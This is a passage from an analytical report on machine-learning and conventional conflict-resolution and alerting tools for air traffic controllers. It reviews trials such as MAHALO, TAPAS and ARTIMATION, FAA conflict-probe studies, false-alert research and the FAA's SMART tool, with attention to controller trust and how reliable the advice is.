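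Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, which Westin considers the most striking result. One possible cause is a bias against automation. In a follow-up with five experienced controllers, the researchers presented some advice as coming from a colleague and some as coming from software. The controllers preferred the human adviser in questionnaires, but their decisions in the simulator did not show this preference. With only five participants, the study could have missed any difference that was not very large.

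A more likely cause is that controllers are inconsistent. When Westin analysed the conflicts they had solved by hand, controllers were consistent in their broad approach, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of another or behind, but not in the direction of the turn or the exact heading. A replay of one past solution is therefore only a rough guide to what the same controller would do today.

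### MAHALO's three kinds of advice

A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the recordings with software and tried it with controllers in Italy and Sweden. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report the main results. The system was a hybrid, because one part learned from controllers' solutions and another learned by trial and error:

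| Advice | How the researchers produced it | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | They looked for consistent patterns in each controller's own solutions | No |
| Group | They trained a neural network on many controllers' solutions | Yes |
| Optimal | They used reinforcement learning to tune a conventional method | Yes |

Before the main trial, each controller resolved 36 conflicts by hand, six repetitions of six scenarios. The group network received a small image of the solution-space diagram, the circle of safe and unsafe headings and speeds described earlier. It chose one of 16 ranges of heading change, such as a right turn of 11 to 15 degrees. The researchers also planned to train a separate network for each controller, but they had too little data for stable learning. They therefore based the personal advice, the most personalised in the trial, on observed patterns rather than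 a learned model.

The optimal advice was not based on controllers' habits. It combined a learning program with a conventional method that treats an aircraft as attracted to its destination and repelled by other traffic. To avoid losses of separation while keeping detours short, the program adjusted the method's target distance between two aircraft and how early the method acted.

Four to six weeks after the first session, the controllers supervised software that handled routine tasks, detected the conflict and suggested a heading. Each suggestion appeared on one of three displays. The simplest showed only a line for the new heading, the next added the solution-space diagram, and the most detailed also explained the solution in text, including the target separation. Every controller worked each of two scenarios nine times, once for each combination of advice and display.

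Thirty-four controllers took part, and the analysis covers 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Other papers from the project give totals of 35 and 36. The sector was about 100 nautical miles across and held up to 22 aircraft, but each scenario had only one conflict, between two aircraft at the same level. Their tracks crossed at 68 degrees in one scenario and 134 degrees in the other.

The researchers did not vary density or complexity, introduce abnormal events or deliberately make any advice wrong. The MAHALO team had originally planned to examine traffic complexity and degraded operation. Its simulator could also model wind and slow pilots, but the team left out some available features to keep conditions controlled, according to MAHALO's *Project Deliverables*.

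### Results from Italy and Sweden

No kind of advice was the favourite throughout:

| Site and crossing angle | How controllers responded to the advice | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Usually accepted optimal advice unchanged and made small changes to the rest | Optimal highest |
| Italy, 134° | No significant difference | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, 68° | Usually accepted personal advice unchanged and often altered the rest | Personal and optimal above group |
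| Sweden, 134° | Usually accepted personal and group advice unchanged and often altered optimal advice | Personal and group above optimal |

Part of the explanation is that "optimal" meant different things at the two sites, where the reinforcement-learning program had different options to choose from. In Italy the optimal advice came 20 seconds into the run, asked for a turn of about 15 degrees and aimed to keep the aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden it came more than a minute later and aimed for over 10 miles, which was later and with a wider margin than most Swedish controllers' own solutions.

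The Italian controllers' preference for optimal advice may not be evidence against strategic conformance. In the 68-degree scenario, they rated the optimal advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice, which was modelled on them. They also changed the optimal advice less. Their final separation differed from the advised one by an average of 0.54 miles with optimal advice and 1.62 miles with personal advice. The personal models were based on only six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, direction of turn and final separation. In this scenario, the personal models probably failed to capture what the controllers preferred, and the optimal model came closer by chance.

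Acceptance is also hard to compare with the MUFASA figures. Italian controllers could alter a suggestion but had no button to reject it, and they had to resolve the conflict by instructing the aircraft the software had chosen. The Swedish version added a reject button, which let controllers instruct the other aircraft instead. The trial therefore measured how much controllers changed the advice more than whether they accepted it.

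The kind of advice affected rated workload in only one of the four cases, the Italian 134-degree scenario (*p* = 0.044). Workload there rose as the advice became less personal, but no pair of conditions differed significantly. The main trial had no runs without advice, so it could not show whether the tool itself reduced workload.

Transparency had no significant effect of its own on any measure. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they had more information. Westin and colleagues suggest that when a display states the intended separation, controllers more easily notice that they would have chosen a different one.

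To examine this, the researchers divided the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the optimal advice's target. In the Italian 134-degree scenario with the fullest display, the half with similar habits typically left the advised separation unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 miles. The halves were small, with nine controllers each in Italy and seven in Sweden. Seven measures, three displays and four cases also allow up to 84 comparisons, of which about four would reach significance by chance. Eleven reached significance, one of them in the opposite direction to the rest. A preference for familiar separation distances is therefore plausible, but no single difference is strong evidence for it.

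CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project, points out that when a tool gives poor advice, showing controllers how the tool works should make them accept less of that advice. Acceptance is therefore the wrong measure of whether transparency works. A better measure would be the difference between how often controllers accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice, but a trial must include bad advice to measure this.

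In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) draw a stronger conclusion from the same trials. They argue that highly conformal advice with little explanation brought the greatest benefit, and that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is "doing the right thing". But their scheme describes conformal advice as the right thing and unfamiliar advice as strange, which assumes that familiar solutions are sound. The trials did not test that assumption.

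### Learning one controller's habits

MAHALO's personal networks failed with 36 conflicts from each controller, which shows how much data imitation needs. Guleria (2024), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, also trained programs to imitate controllers, an approach called behaviour cloning. Eight controllers resolved conflicts in a simulated Singapore sector, and a chain of models learned to predict each decision in turn, including which aircraft to move, when to start the manoeuvre and how far to turn. For a version of this work with two personal models, Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflicts from two controllers, according to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control*.

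To test the models on imperfect data, Guleria added random noise of up to 7.5%. The models still matched the controller's choice of aircraft more than 92.7% of the time. Their average errors stayed below 5.3 nautical miles for the start of the manoeuvre and 5.3 degrees for the heading.

These figures measure how closely the advice matches the controller's own decisions, not whether it is safe. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 5.3 miles in 42 seconds. A 5.3-degree heading error puts it 3.7 miles off the intended track after 40 miles, which is most of the usual separation minimum. An imitation can therefore be close enough for controllers to recognise as their own approach and still fail to keep aircraft apart, so its safety would have to be checked separately.

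When Guleria let controllers choose between solutions, they picked one that matched their own strategy in more than 70% of scenarios. This is close to the 75% of replays that controllers accepted in MUFASA, although choosing among solutions is a different task from accepting a single suggestion. Guleria leaves more complex conflicts and the models' performance elsewhere to future research. Added noise only crudely simulates faulty data, and it does not simulate an emergency or a storm.

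Experience may affect how much conformance matters. The survey, published in the journal *Aerospace* in 2025, describes how two of Guleria's controllers responded to each other's solutions. One was highly consistent and accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other had less radar experience and sometimes adopted the first controller's approach because it seemed more efficient. If this holds more widely, experienced controllers would benefit most from advice tailored to them and be the easiest for a model to imitate, but two people are far too few to establish this.

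The survey also covers an attempt to combine familiarity with efficiency. Guleria and colleagues gave each candidate manoeuvre one score for resemblance to the controller's habits and another for travel time, and a chosen weight determined how much each counted:

total score = *w* × conformance + (1 − *w*) × efficiency

Controllers liked the most conformal advice best, the balanced advice almost as much and the most efficient advice least. The balanced version may be worth having, since it shortens the route with little loss of acceptance. However, neither acceptance nor route length measures how safe the manoeuvre remains if the wind changes or the pilot is slow to respond.

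The survey concludes that personalisation is important to acceptance and that individual models tend to achieve the highest acceptance rates. The second claim is too strong, given that MAHALO produced mixed results and had no learned personal models. The survey covers papers from 2015 to 2024, found by searching titles, and most of the methods it describes were tested on isolated, artificial conflicts. It also warns that research on advice for controllers has paid little attention to over-trust, the risk that a tool designed to win acceptance will also persuade people to accept bad advice.

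### TAPAS and advice that controllers disagreed with

The European project TAPAS tested a reinforcement-learning program that resolved conflicts between aircraft and was not designed to imitate the controller using it. Valle, Lema and colleagues describe the program in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. It used a year of flight plans, radar tracks and controllers' clearances from en route sectors around Barcelona. It could change an aircraft's level, heading or speed, or send it directly to a later point on its route. A second program looked for conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead.

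Spanish controllers tried the program for three days in simulations of two high-altitude sectors near Madrid, one sector at a time. The simulations replayed traffic from three summer days in 2019 on the platform that Spanish controllers use at work, and a person played the pilots. This was more realistic than MAHALO's short scenarios with a single planned conflict. The program's training data came from Barcelona airspace, so the trial also tested it in airspace it had not been trained on. However, Valle and colleagues do not report the number of controllers, the aircraft counts, any comparison of easy and hard traffic, or how often the program's solutions worked. The trial is therefore weak evidence about reliability and no evidence about how reliability changes with traffic density.

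Controllers in the trial tended to accept the program's clearance if it solved the conflict, even when they would have chosen a different one. They did so both when the program only made suggestions and when it carried out its solutions while they monitored. This suggests that a lack of conformance need not prevent acceptance. Controllers may have used good judgement, since accepting a workable solution saves time, or they may not have looked far beyond the original conflict. The trial lacked the data on secondary conflicts needed to tell which explanation is right.

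The controllers found faults in the advice. They wanted it to account for basic facts about each flight, such as the highest level an aircraft can reach, and, when there was a choice, to descend an aircraft that was due to descend anyway. They also wanted to see one solution by default, with others available on request.

The display listed the aircraft in each conflict, the time left, the predicted separation and a ranked set of clearances, but did not explain how the program had reached those clearances. Controllers found this sufficient and thought that more explanation would add little in the time available. A graphic of the conflicting paths added little to what they could already see on the radar screen. Valle and colleagues concluded that accurate solutions matter more than explanations in this task, and that one bad failure can quickly destroy trust built over a long time.

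TAPAS is also the only one of these projects whose trials included a failing tool. In some runs the program malfunctioned while it was in charge of resolving conflicts, and the controller noticed and took over every time. This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues expected it from well-trained controllers and do not report the number of runs, the traffic or the kind of malfunction. A program that stops working is easier to notice than one that keeps giving plausible but faulty advice. The controllers worried that months of monitoring would erode the skills they would need to take over.

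### ARTIMATION and the cost of explanations

ARTIMATION compared three ways of presenting the same advice. The advice came not from machine learning but from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate plans and keeps mostly the best. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports that the participants were 11 experts, most of them instructors and the rest former controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training. The sessions ran between July and October 2022, according to CORDIS.

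Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then saw a solution in one of three forms:

- The "black box" display showed the new paths, the instructions to give and the order in which to give them.
- The heat map added green areas where the aircraft could safely fly and red areas where they would conflict.
- The storyboard set out the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest safe moment to act.

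Participants could study the display for 30 to 60 seconds before drawing their own solution. The traffic was adapted from a 2016 recording and set in a fictional training sector. The researchers made some scenarios harder by adding aircraft to the conflict or changing the surrounding traffic, and three controllers checked the difficulty. These changes varied complexity, partly through density, but the paper gives no aircraft counts. The scenarios included no abnormal events or deliberately wrong solutions.

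Explanations did not help participants understand the algorithm's choices in hard scenarios. On a five-point scale, participants' understanding of why the algorithm had chosen a solution fell from an average of about 4.3 in easy scenarios to 3.44 in hard ones, where the average was the same for all three displays. Participants found the solution itself easiest to understand on the black box display, in both easy and hard scenarios.

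In discussions afterwards, all 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. Students were more divided, with six of the 10 favouring the black box for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Even the students who liked the heat map warned that it took longer to read in complex conflicts. The experiment probably understates this drawback, because it gave everyone at least 30 seconds with each display, and a controller with several conflicts might not have that long.

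Students trusted the advice more than experts did (*p* = 0.009). Hurter and colleagues report that experts tended to compare each suggestion with their own solution and treat their own as the benchmark, while students treated the two as equals. Some experts would have spread a change across several aircraft to avoid delaying one flight too much, but the algorithm tended to move as few as possible. CORDIS describes a similar mismatch in MAHALO, whose advice always moved one aircraft, although some controllers would have turned both slightly. CORDIS adds that such advice may steer controllers towards the software's approach, and that comparing it with their own plan is an extra task.

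### Familiar advice and sound advice

None of these trials shows that the advice controllers accept is more likely to be sound than the advice they reject. By Bayes' rule, acceptance is evidence of soundness only if controllers accept sound advice more often than faulty advice:

odds that accepted advice is sound = odds that any advice is sound × (share of sound advice accepted ÷ share of faulty advice accepted)

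If a tool is right 90% of the time, the odds that its advice is sound are 9 to 1. If controllers accept 75% of both its sound and its faulty advice, the odds for accepted advice are still 9 to 1, so their acceptance is no evidence that the advice is sound. If they still accept 75% of the sound advice but only 15% of the faulty advice, the odds rise to 45 to 1. MUFASA measured how often controllers accept sound advice, but neither it nor the later trials reported how often they accept faulty advice.

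An invented comparison shows why this matters to a developer. One tool imitates the controller and the other optimises. Controllers accept familiar and unfamiliar advice at the MUFASA rates and, as a worst case, cannot tell sound advice from faulty:

| | Imitating tool | Optimising tool |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in the controller's own style | 90% | 30% |
| Sound advice | 90% | 98% |
| Advice accepted | 73% | 62% |
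| Faulty suggestions accepted, per 1,000 | 73 | 12 |
| Sound suggestions rejected, per 1,000 | 242 | 371 |

A developer who chose between the tools by how often controllers accept their advice would pick the imitating tool, although it leads to six times as many accepted errors. Real controllers would catch some of those errors, but the ones that fit their own style may be the hardest to catch. If a controller tends to overlook aircraft climbing from below, a model trained on that controller's solutions may learn to overlook them too. The tool and the controller would then agree, which would make both seem right. Westin warns that personalised tools can influence trust regardless of how well they perform.

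There is better evidence that controllers reject good advice. In MUFASA, they turned down 43% of their colleagues' workable solutions. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) also report in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* that participants rejected some valid solutions only because these did not match their own strategy. Rejecting a workable solution is not always a mistake. One ARTIMATION participant was reluctant to accept someone else's solution because it might leave them unable to recover quickly if something went wrong. A slightly longer route may be safer than a shorter one if the controller understands it better and can correct problems more easily.

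MUFASA's controllers accepted more advice in busy traffic, and ARTIMATION's participants expected to do the same, but in the simulations described earlier, learned resolvers generally failed more often as traffic increased. Suppose a tool is wrong 4% of the time in quiet traffic and 12% in dense traffic, and controllers again cannot tell which advice is faulty. At MUFASA's acceptance rates, they would accept 23 faulty suggestions per 1,000 in quiet traffic and 90 in dense traffic. To calibrate their trust well, controllers would need to become more selective as the tool became less reliable.

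MUFASA's method could test this directly. Researchers could add a third aircraft so that a controller's own solution causes a secondary conflict, then replay that solution and compare the controller's response to it with their response to a colleague's solution that has the same fault. Including sound versions of both solutions would separate the effect of familiarity from that of soundness. Running the experiment in both quiet and dense traffic would also show whether controllers get worse at telling good advice from bad as the sector fills.

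## Studies of conflict tools in service

Controllers already use conflict alerts and probes every day, and nearly all of these tools are conventional software. Records from these tools can show how accurate a mature tool is on real flight paths and whether controllers stop responding when many of its alerts are false, but they can't show how often a machine-learning model would be right.

### The American conflict probe on real flight paths

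American en route controllers have a short-term alert, Conflict Alert, that flashes the labels of two conflicting aircraft on the radar display. They also have a conflict probe, and neither tool uses machine learning. When Rein and colleagues assessed the probe in 2012, its warnings appeared only on a second screen, meant for the assistant who works beside the radar controller. A controller working alone in heavy traffic was likely to look at that screen little or not at all. The FAA was considering adding the warnings to the radar display, but controllers generally thought too many were false.

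Rein and colleagues took their data from two FAA engineering studies, in which engineers shifted the recorded tracks of real flights in time to create more conflicts. For instance, if one flight crossed a route ten minutes ahead of another, starting it ten minutes later would bring the two together. The engineers then ran the probe on the shifted traffic and checked its warnings against the resulting conflicts.

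The Washington data had about 17,000 encounters, defined as pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other at the same moment. The Chicago study used wider limits of 30 miles and 5,000 feet, and had about 11,000 encounters. The probe almost never missed a conflict completely, so nearly all the misses are alerts that came too late.

| Measure | Washington, original software | Washington, best improved version | Chicago, unfiltered | Chicago, off-route flights left out |
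|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, counting correct rejections | 0.918 | 0.964 | 0.876 | 0.948 |
| Reliability, ignoring correct rejections | 0.104 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 0.244 |
| Hit rate | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.939 | 0.989 |
| False alarm rate | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.126 | 0.053 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.105 | 0.198 | 0.120 | 0.245 |

The engineers tried 30 improved versions on the Washington traffic, and the table gives the best value any of them reached on each of the five measures. The values may come from different versions, so possibly no single version reached all five.

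As in the earlier worked example, counting correct rejections raises the warnings' score sharply, from 0.192 to 0.964. The lower score is close to the positive predictive value of 0.198 because there were so few misses. That value means about four false alerts for every real one, still a large improvement on the original software's eight or nine.

That improvement came entirely from fewer false alerts. None of the 30 versions matched the original software's hit rate, although the best came within a percentage point. A developer who looked only at positive predictive value would not notice that slightly more conflicts now triggered a late alert or no alert at all.

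Alerts were right more often in Chicago than in Washington, even though the probe flagged a larger share of harmless encounters in Chicago. The published rates imply that about 1% of encounters in Washington were conflicts, compared with 1.7% in Chicago. At Washington's conflict rate, Chicago's positive predictive value would have been about 0.16 instead of 0.245. But the conflict rates depend partly on how the engineers shifted the tracks, so neither centre's positive predictive value can be used to predict how often alerts there would be right on an ordinary day.

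Some of the alerts counted as false in the table were for aircraft that came close to a conflict. A second analysis of the Washington data counted a pair that passed just over 5 miles apart as partly a conflict, since many controllers would want to watch it. This raised the best positive predictive value to 0.348, or fewer than two false alerts for each real one.

The false alarm rate, however, is probably misleadingly low because of the distant pairs mentioned earlier. If only one in five of the harmless encounters deserved attention, and all the false alerts came from that fifth, the rate would be 17.5% instead of 3.5%. The positive predictive value would stay the same, because it doesn't use correct rejections.

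### Why 65% reliability is not a standard

Rein and colleagues also wanted to know how accurate a tool must be before it helps. They pooled 34 comparisons from 12 experiments in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. For each comparison they calculated the effect size *d*, which is the average gain from the aid divided by the standard deviation of people's scores, and then fitted a straight line:

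*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The line crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65. On this estimate, people do better without the aid when its reliability is below that point. The 95% interval for the crossing point is wide, running from 0.39 to 0.72, and its lower end corresponds to an aid that is usually wrong.

The line gives opposite predictions for the Washington probe, depending on how the same set of alerts is counted. At a reliability of 0.964, it predicts that the probe would improve performance by 2.2 standard deviations, and at 0.192, it predicts a loss of 3.3. A threshold could work only if correct rejections were always counted the same way, and the counting differed across the 12 experiments. Correct rejections made up as much as 95% of all events in some experiments, while others reported none. One experiment used an aid that was 95% reliable but flagged only 40% of the targets.

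The experiments also represent controllers' work poorly. Only one, Rovira and Parasuraman's experiment with faulty conflict probes, involved air traffic control. The others included driving, baggage screening, drone operation and artificial visual searches, and most of the participants were not experts. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced controllers might perform worse with an aid that is 80% or even 90% reliable.

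The crossing point depends on very little evidence. All nine results in which the aid did harm came from two studies by the same research group, using similar tasks, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. Students in one visual search experiment gained about six standard deviations from the aid. Removing that experiment's two largest results lowers the crossing point to 0.62 and cuts the share of variation that reliability explains from 24% to 13%.

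Even the wide interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled the 34 comparisons as if they were independent, although some experiments contributed several and one contributed six. An earlier analysis by Wickens and Dixon had put the threshold at 70%, but this is weak confirmation because nine of the 12 experiments were in both analyses.

The meta-analysis doesn't provide an alternative threshold either, because it found no significant relationship between an aid's benefit and its hit rate or positive predictive value. There were too few comparable experiments to conclude that those measures are unimportant. Rein and colleagues concluded that the FAA needed simulations with controllers in which the probe's accuracy was deliberately varied.

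### Moving the probe to the radar display

The FAA's next simulation was supposed to provide that. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, recruited eight fully qualified controllers with an average of 26 years' experience. They worked alone in a simulated high-altitude sector near Indianapolis, in 12 runs of 50 minutes each. Traffic varied within each run between 33% and 125% of the level at which American software warns managers that a sector may become too busy.

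The researchers planned to vary the probe's reliability by changing the size of the box it draws around each aircraft's predicted position. A larger box produces earlier warnings but more false ones. Errors in setting up the simulation left the box the same size in every run, and alert reliability was lower than the researchers had intended in many runs. They analysed the six of each controller's 12 runs that had gone mostly to plan. These still allowed them to compare three things:

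- **The display.** The warnings appeared either on the assistant's screen alone or on the radar display as well.
- **The software.** The original version gave a red alert when two predicted paths came too close, and a yellow one when only the boxes around them did. The improved version drew narrower boxes for the near future and wider ones further ahead. It also recalculated each conflict before showing an alert. On the radar display, it gave red alerts for conflicts between aircraft but no yellow ones.
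- **Radar noise.** The aircraft positions either had the small random errors of real radar or had none.

The controllers used the conflict probe only when it was on the radar display. Despite its low reliability, it helped them there, cutting the average time they took to correct a poor altitude clearance by more than half. They found the original version's many yellow alerts a nuisance, although they still wanted some warning of aircraft pairs that would pass just outside the separation minimum. With the improved software, they reported fewer nuisance alerts and less distraction, and measurements of blood oxygen in the brain suggested a lower workload.

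The observers who watched each run noticed that controllers seemed to have less situation awareness with the probe on the radar display, because they reacted to its warnings instead of finding conflicts themselves. This would make a missed conflict more dangerous. Controllers can make corrections faster and still have weaker awareness, but the speed of corrections is much easier to measure.

Willems and colleagues conclude that controllers would accept alerts less reliable than those of the system then in service. The result suggests that a probe can be useful even when well under half of its alerts are correct. It doesn't establish how unreliable a probe can be and still be useful, because the one setting meant to vary reliability stayed fixed. The volunteers also came from a national user group for the same computer system, and may have been more patient with it than most of their colleagues.

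### Whether controllers ignore true alerts

In the simulation, controllers knew that researchers were watching. Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system*, studied normal work instead. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts from the conventional Conflict Alert system at five facilities to look for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who hear many false alarms respond late to a true one, or not at all. For each alert, they determined whether it was true and whether an aircraft then changed its path.

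A little under half of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts also had more alerts that drew no response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there were ignoring true alerts or responding to them more slowly. In many cases an aircraft had already begun to change course before the alert appeared, which suggests that the controller had seen the conflict first.

This is better evidence about daily work than any laboratory result, and it makes a strong cry-wolf effect in these facilities unlikely. But most of the conflicts in the sample were ones that controllers could find without help. False alarms would do the most harm when the controller has not noticed a conflict and the alert is the only warning. Such cases are rare in a sample of this size. Radar tracks also don't show whether a controller believed an alert or had already decided to turn the aircraft.

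Another weakness of the comparison between facilities is that it included only five, and a correlation across five points has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. A facility with many false alerts may also differ from the others in traffic, airspace or controller experience.

In complex conflicts, where the geometry was hard to picture, controllers seemed to rely more on the system to warn them but were less likely to comply when it did. If that pattern extends to resolution advisories, controllers may be least willing to follow advice in the conflicts where they most need it. An advisory also takes longer to check than an alert, so the reassuring result about false alerts doesn't necessarily apply to faulty advice.

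### A West African system with two valid alerts in 11 months

A Cranfield University study, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* by Diack, Blundell and Li, found a much higher share of false alerts. It examined every short-term conflict alert from one West African system, which used conventional software, between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the 315 alerts and judged 313 of them false, or 99.4%, although the paper prints 99.99%.

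| What set off the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| One aircraft that the system treated as two | 229 |
| False positions with no real aircraft at either | 29 |
| Two aircraft that were far enough apart | 55 |
| Two aircraft that were too close | 2 |

Most of the errors therefore came from combining position data, not from predicting where aircraft would go. The system received each aircraft's position from both radar and the aircraft's ADS-B broadcast. Sometimes it failed to merge the two, so it displayed two tracks for one aircraft and warned that they were about to collide.

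The paper gives two explanations for the 55 alerts about properly separated aircraft. The results section attributes them to the way the system was configured, while the discussion attributes them to controllers who closed an aircraft's electronic record before it had left their airspace. The two causes could combine, as one example shows. An aircraft was leaving at 37,000 feet as another entered at 36,000, so they were separated by the full vertical minimum of 1,000 feet. The controller had already closed the first aircraft's record, and the system gave an alert. The controllers knew that closing records early caused alerts, but it leaves one fewer active flight to manage, so a busy controller has a reason to do something that makes the tool less reliable.

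Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their situation awareness. Seven said they usually suppressed the alerts because there were so many. But 315 alerts in 11 months is slightly less than one a day for the whole airspace. Controllers can't have spent much time on them, so the reported workload probably reflects the interruption, or other alarms from the same system, more than the number of alerts.

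The seven controllers who reported suppressing alerts are the clearest sign of a cry-wolf effect in any of these studies, though the survey did not observe what they did. The log contained only two valid alerts and no incidents, which is too little to show whether anyone would have overlooked a real conflict. The difference from the American result is still plausible. A controller who knows that about half of all alerts are real has good reason to look at every one, but much less reason if only one in 158 is real.

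The researchers suggest exploring machine learning to reduce the false alerts. These data would be risky to train on. A program that suppressed every alert would have been right 99.4% of the time. A more selective one might learn that two tracks at the same level and almost no distance apart are nearly always one aircraft, and so suppress the alert for a real collision course. Merging the radar and broadcast positions correctly would remove 258 of the 313 false alerts without machine learning. The researchers also recommend this, along with telling controllers to leave records open until aircraft have left the airspace.

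The study also shows why a good conflict model doesn't guarantee good advice. A learned resolver that received the same duplicate track could treat one aircraft as two and calculate a valid but unnecessary manoeuvre to separate them.

### SMART and ARGOS

SMART, the American planning tool, is the only system here that its operator, the FAA, calls AI, though the agency has not specified how much of it uses machine learning. In June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract for a new system to balance traffic against capacity, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). SMART is an addition to that system.

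SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports that it looks for congestion hours or days ahead. Graham (2026), in *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*, quotes the FAA as saying that SMART will "identify potential conflicts before they occur". In June, AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* described these as conflicts of schedule and routing, meaning too many flights needing the same airspace or runway. They are not predicted breaches of the separation minimum.

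In the crossing conflict described earlier, SMART might respond to a forecast of a full sector by recommending that REK0365 leave ten minutes late. It would not recommend a turn to pass behind PRE0405. If the two aircraft still came into conflict at the crossing, the controller would resolve it as before. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, made the same distinction in August, saying that controllers already keep aircraft safely apart and that SMART addresses inefficiency.

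Flow planning can change how well conflict tools work, because it changes how many aircraft they must handle. If better planning cuts a sector's peak from 20 aircraft to 18, the number of aircraft pairs falls by about a fifth, from 190 to 153. A bad forecast can send extra flights into a sector that is already filling up.

The nationwide extension on 10 November 2026 is still the latest announced step. It came 50 days after the launch, according to the dates in Ryan's November report. In their October letter, lawmakers had asked the FAA to suspend the first rollout and to provide details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART would have to meet before it went nationwide. If the 90 days began at the launch, the FAA expanded the system 40 days before the evaluation was due to end.

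The 180 rerouted flights in the FAA's early results amount to fewer than four a day. The average savings cover only those flights, so they leave out recommendations that local managers rejected and any delay the reroutes caused other traffic. A fair comparison would include every flight in the affected airspace, on days with the tool and on similar days without it.

ARGOS, Eurocontrol's rule-based prototype, was not yet in service when Carvell and colleagues wrote about it in January 2026. Until it enters service, any accuracy figures will come from tests, where the developers or evaluators choose the traffic, rather than from daily use.

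### Accuracy in busy periods and bad weather

The most useful evidence about unusual traffic is a by-product of the Chicago study, which reported results with and without encounters in which an aircraft was well off its assigned route. Excluding those encounters cut false alerts from about seven per real alert to three, and late and missed alerts from 6.1% of conflicts to 1.1%.

It is reasonable to exclude aircraft that had left their routes, since the probe can't be expected to predict a route that nobody has entered. Rein and colleagues consider the higher, unfiltered false alarm rate misleading for that reason. But a controller would still see those alerts, and aircraft leave their routes most often when pilots are avoiding storms. The filtered figures are therefore a better measure of the software's quality, while the unfiltered ones better show what a controller might face on a day with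 many undeclared detours. The study did not record why the aircraft had left their routes, so the figures are only indirect evidence about weather.

In the 2016 simulation, Willems and colleagues found that ordinary radar noise made few, if any, differences that they considered important in practice. This doesn't show that false satellite positions would also have little effect, because they can be wrong by miles, while radar noise moves each position only slightly and at random.

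The published figures give even less direct evidence about traffic density. Rein and colleagues report totals for each centre and do not separate quiet hours from busy ones. In the 2016 simulation, traffic varied within every run, so comparisons between whole runs average over quiet and busy minutes. Diack and colleagues say alerts often occur in heavy traffic but do not count them by traffic level.

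Dividing existing data by traffic density could reveal that false alerts become more common in busy traffic, but could easily fail to reveal that the probe starts to miss conflicts. The Washington set contained roughly 170 conflicts, or about 43 at each of four traffic levels if split equally. If the probe gave a timely alert for 39 of the 43, its true hit rate at that level could be anywhere from 78% to 97%. The false alarm rate would be much more precise, between about 2.9% and 4.1%, because there are thousands of harmless encounters.

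The FAA has announced only overall averages for SMART, with no separate results for congested periods or storms. The 180 flights also date from late September to early November, after the summer thunderstorms that disrupt American traffic most. A planning tool is most useful on stormy days, but the weather forecasts it depends on are also least certain then.

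## Designing advice, displays and training around context

If a tool's advice gets worse in storms and heavy traffic, developers can change when it alerts, how much it suggests and when it stops giving advice. Employers can train and roster controllers for the hours when the advice is least reliable. Hardly anyone has tested these measures with machine-learning advice, so most of the evidence comes from conventional tools, rule-based software and expert opinion.

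In a hypothetical sector at 14:00, 16 aircraft are spread evenly and a machine-learning tool suggests ways to resolve conflicts. Forecasters expect thunderstorms to close the sector's western half by 14:30. More traffic is due, and pilots will soon ask to leave their routes. The tool's training data include almost no afternoons like this one.

### Alert thresholds that follow conditions

Suppose a tool estimates that two aircraft will conflict with probability *p*. If *a* is the cost of a false alarm and *b* the cost of a miss, alerting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and staying silent has an expected cost of *pb*. The tool should therefore alert when:

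*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. A false alarm does more harm when the controller is busy, and doubling that harm (*a*) would raise the threshold to almost 10%. But a busy controller is also less likely to find the conflict unaided, so the harm from a miss (*b*) rises too. If *b* quadrupled while *a* doubled, the threshold would fall to 2.6%. Heavy traffic alone is therefore not a good reason to make a tool less sensitive.

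A safer approach is to keep the threshold fixed and let the probability reflect the conditions. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (2024) does this for cruising aircraft with a statistical method. The method uses a set of slightly different wind forecasts to calculate how far apart two aircraft would be, then calculates the probability of a conflict. The paper reports that this is much more accurate than using a confidence interval for the distance.

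Suppose two aircraft are predicted to pass 7 miles apart. By the formula given earlier, the probability of a conflict is 16% if the combined error has a standard deviation of 2 miles, and 31% if it is 4 miles. A tool with a 25% threshold would alert only in the second case, when the wind is more uncertain. However, a wind forecast can't predict which way a pilot will turn to avoid a cloud.

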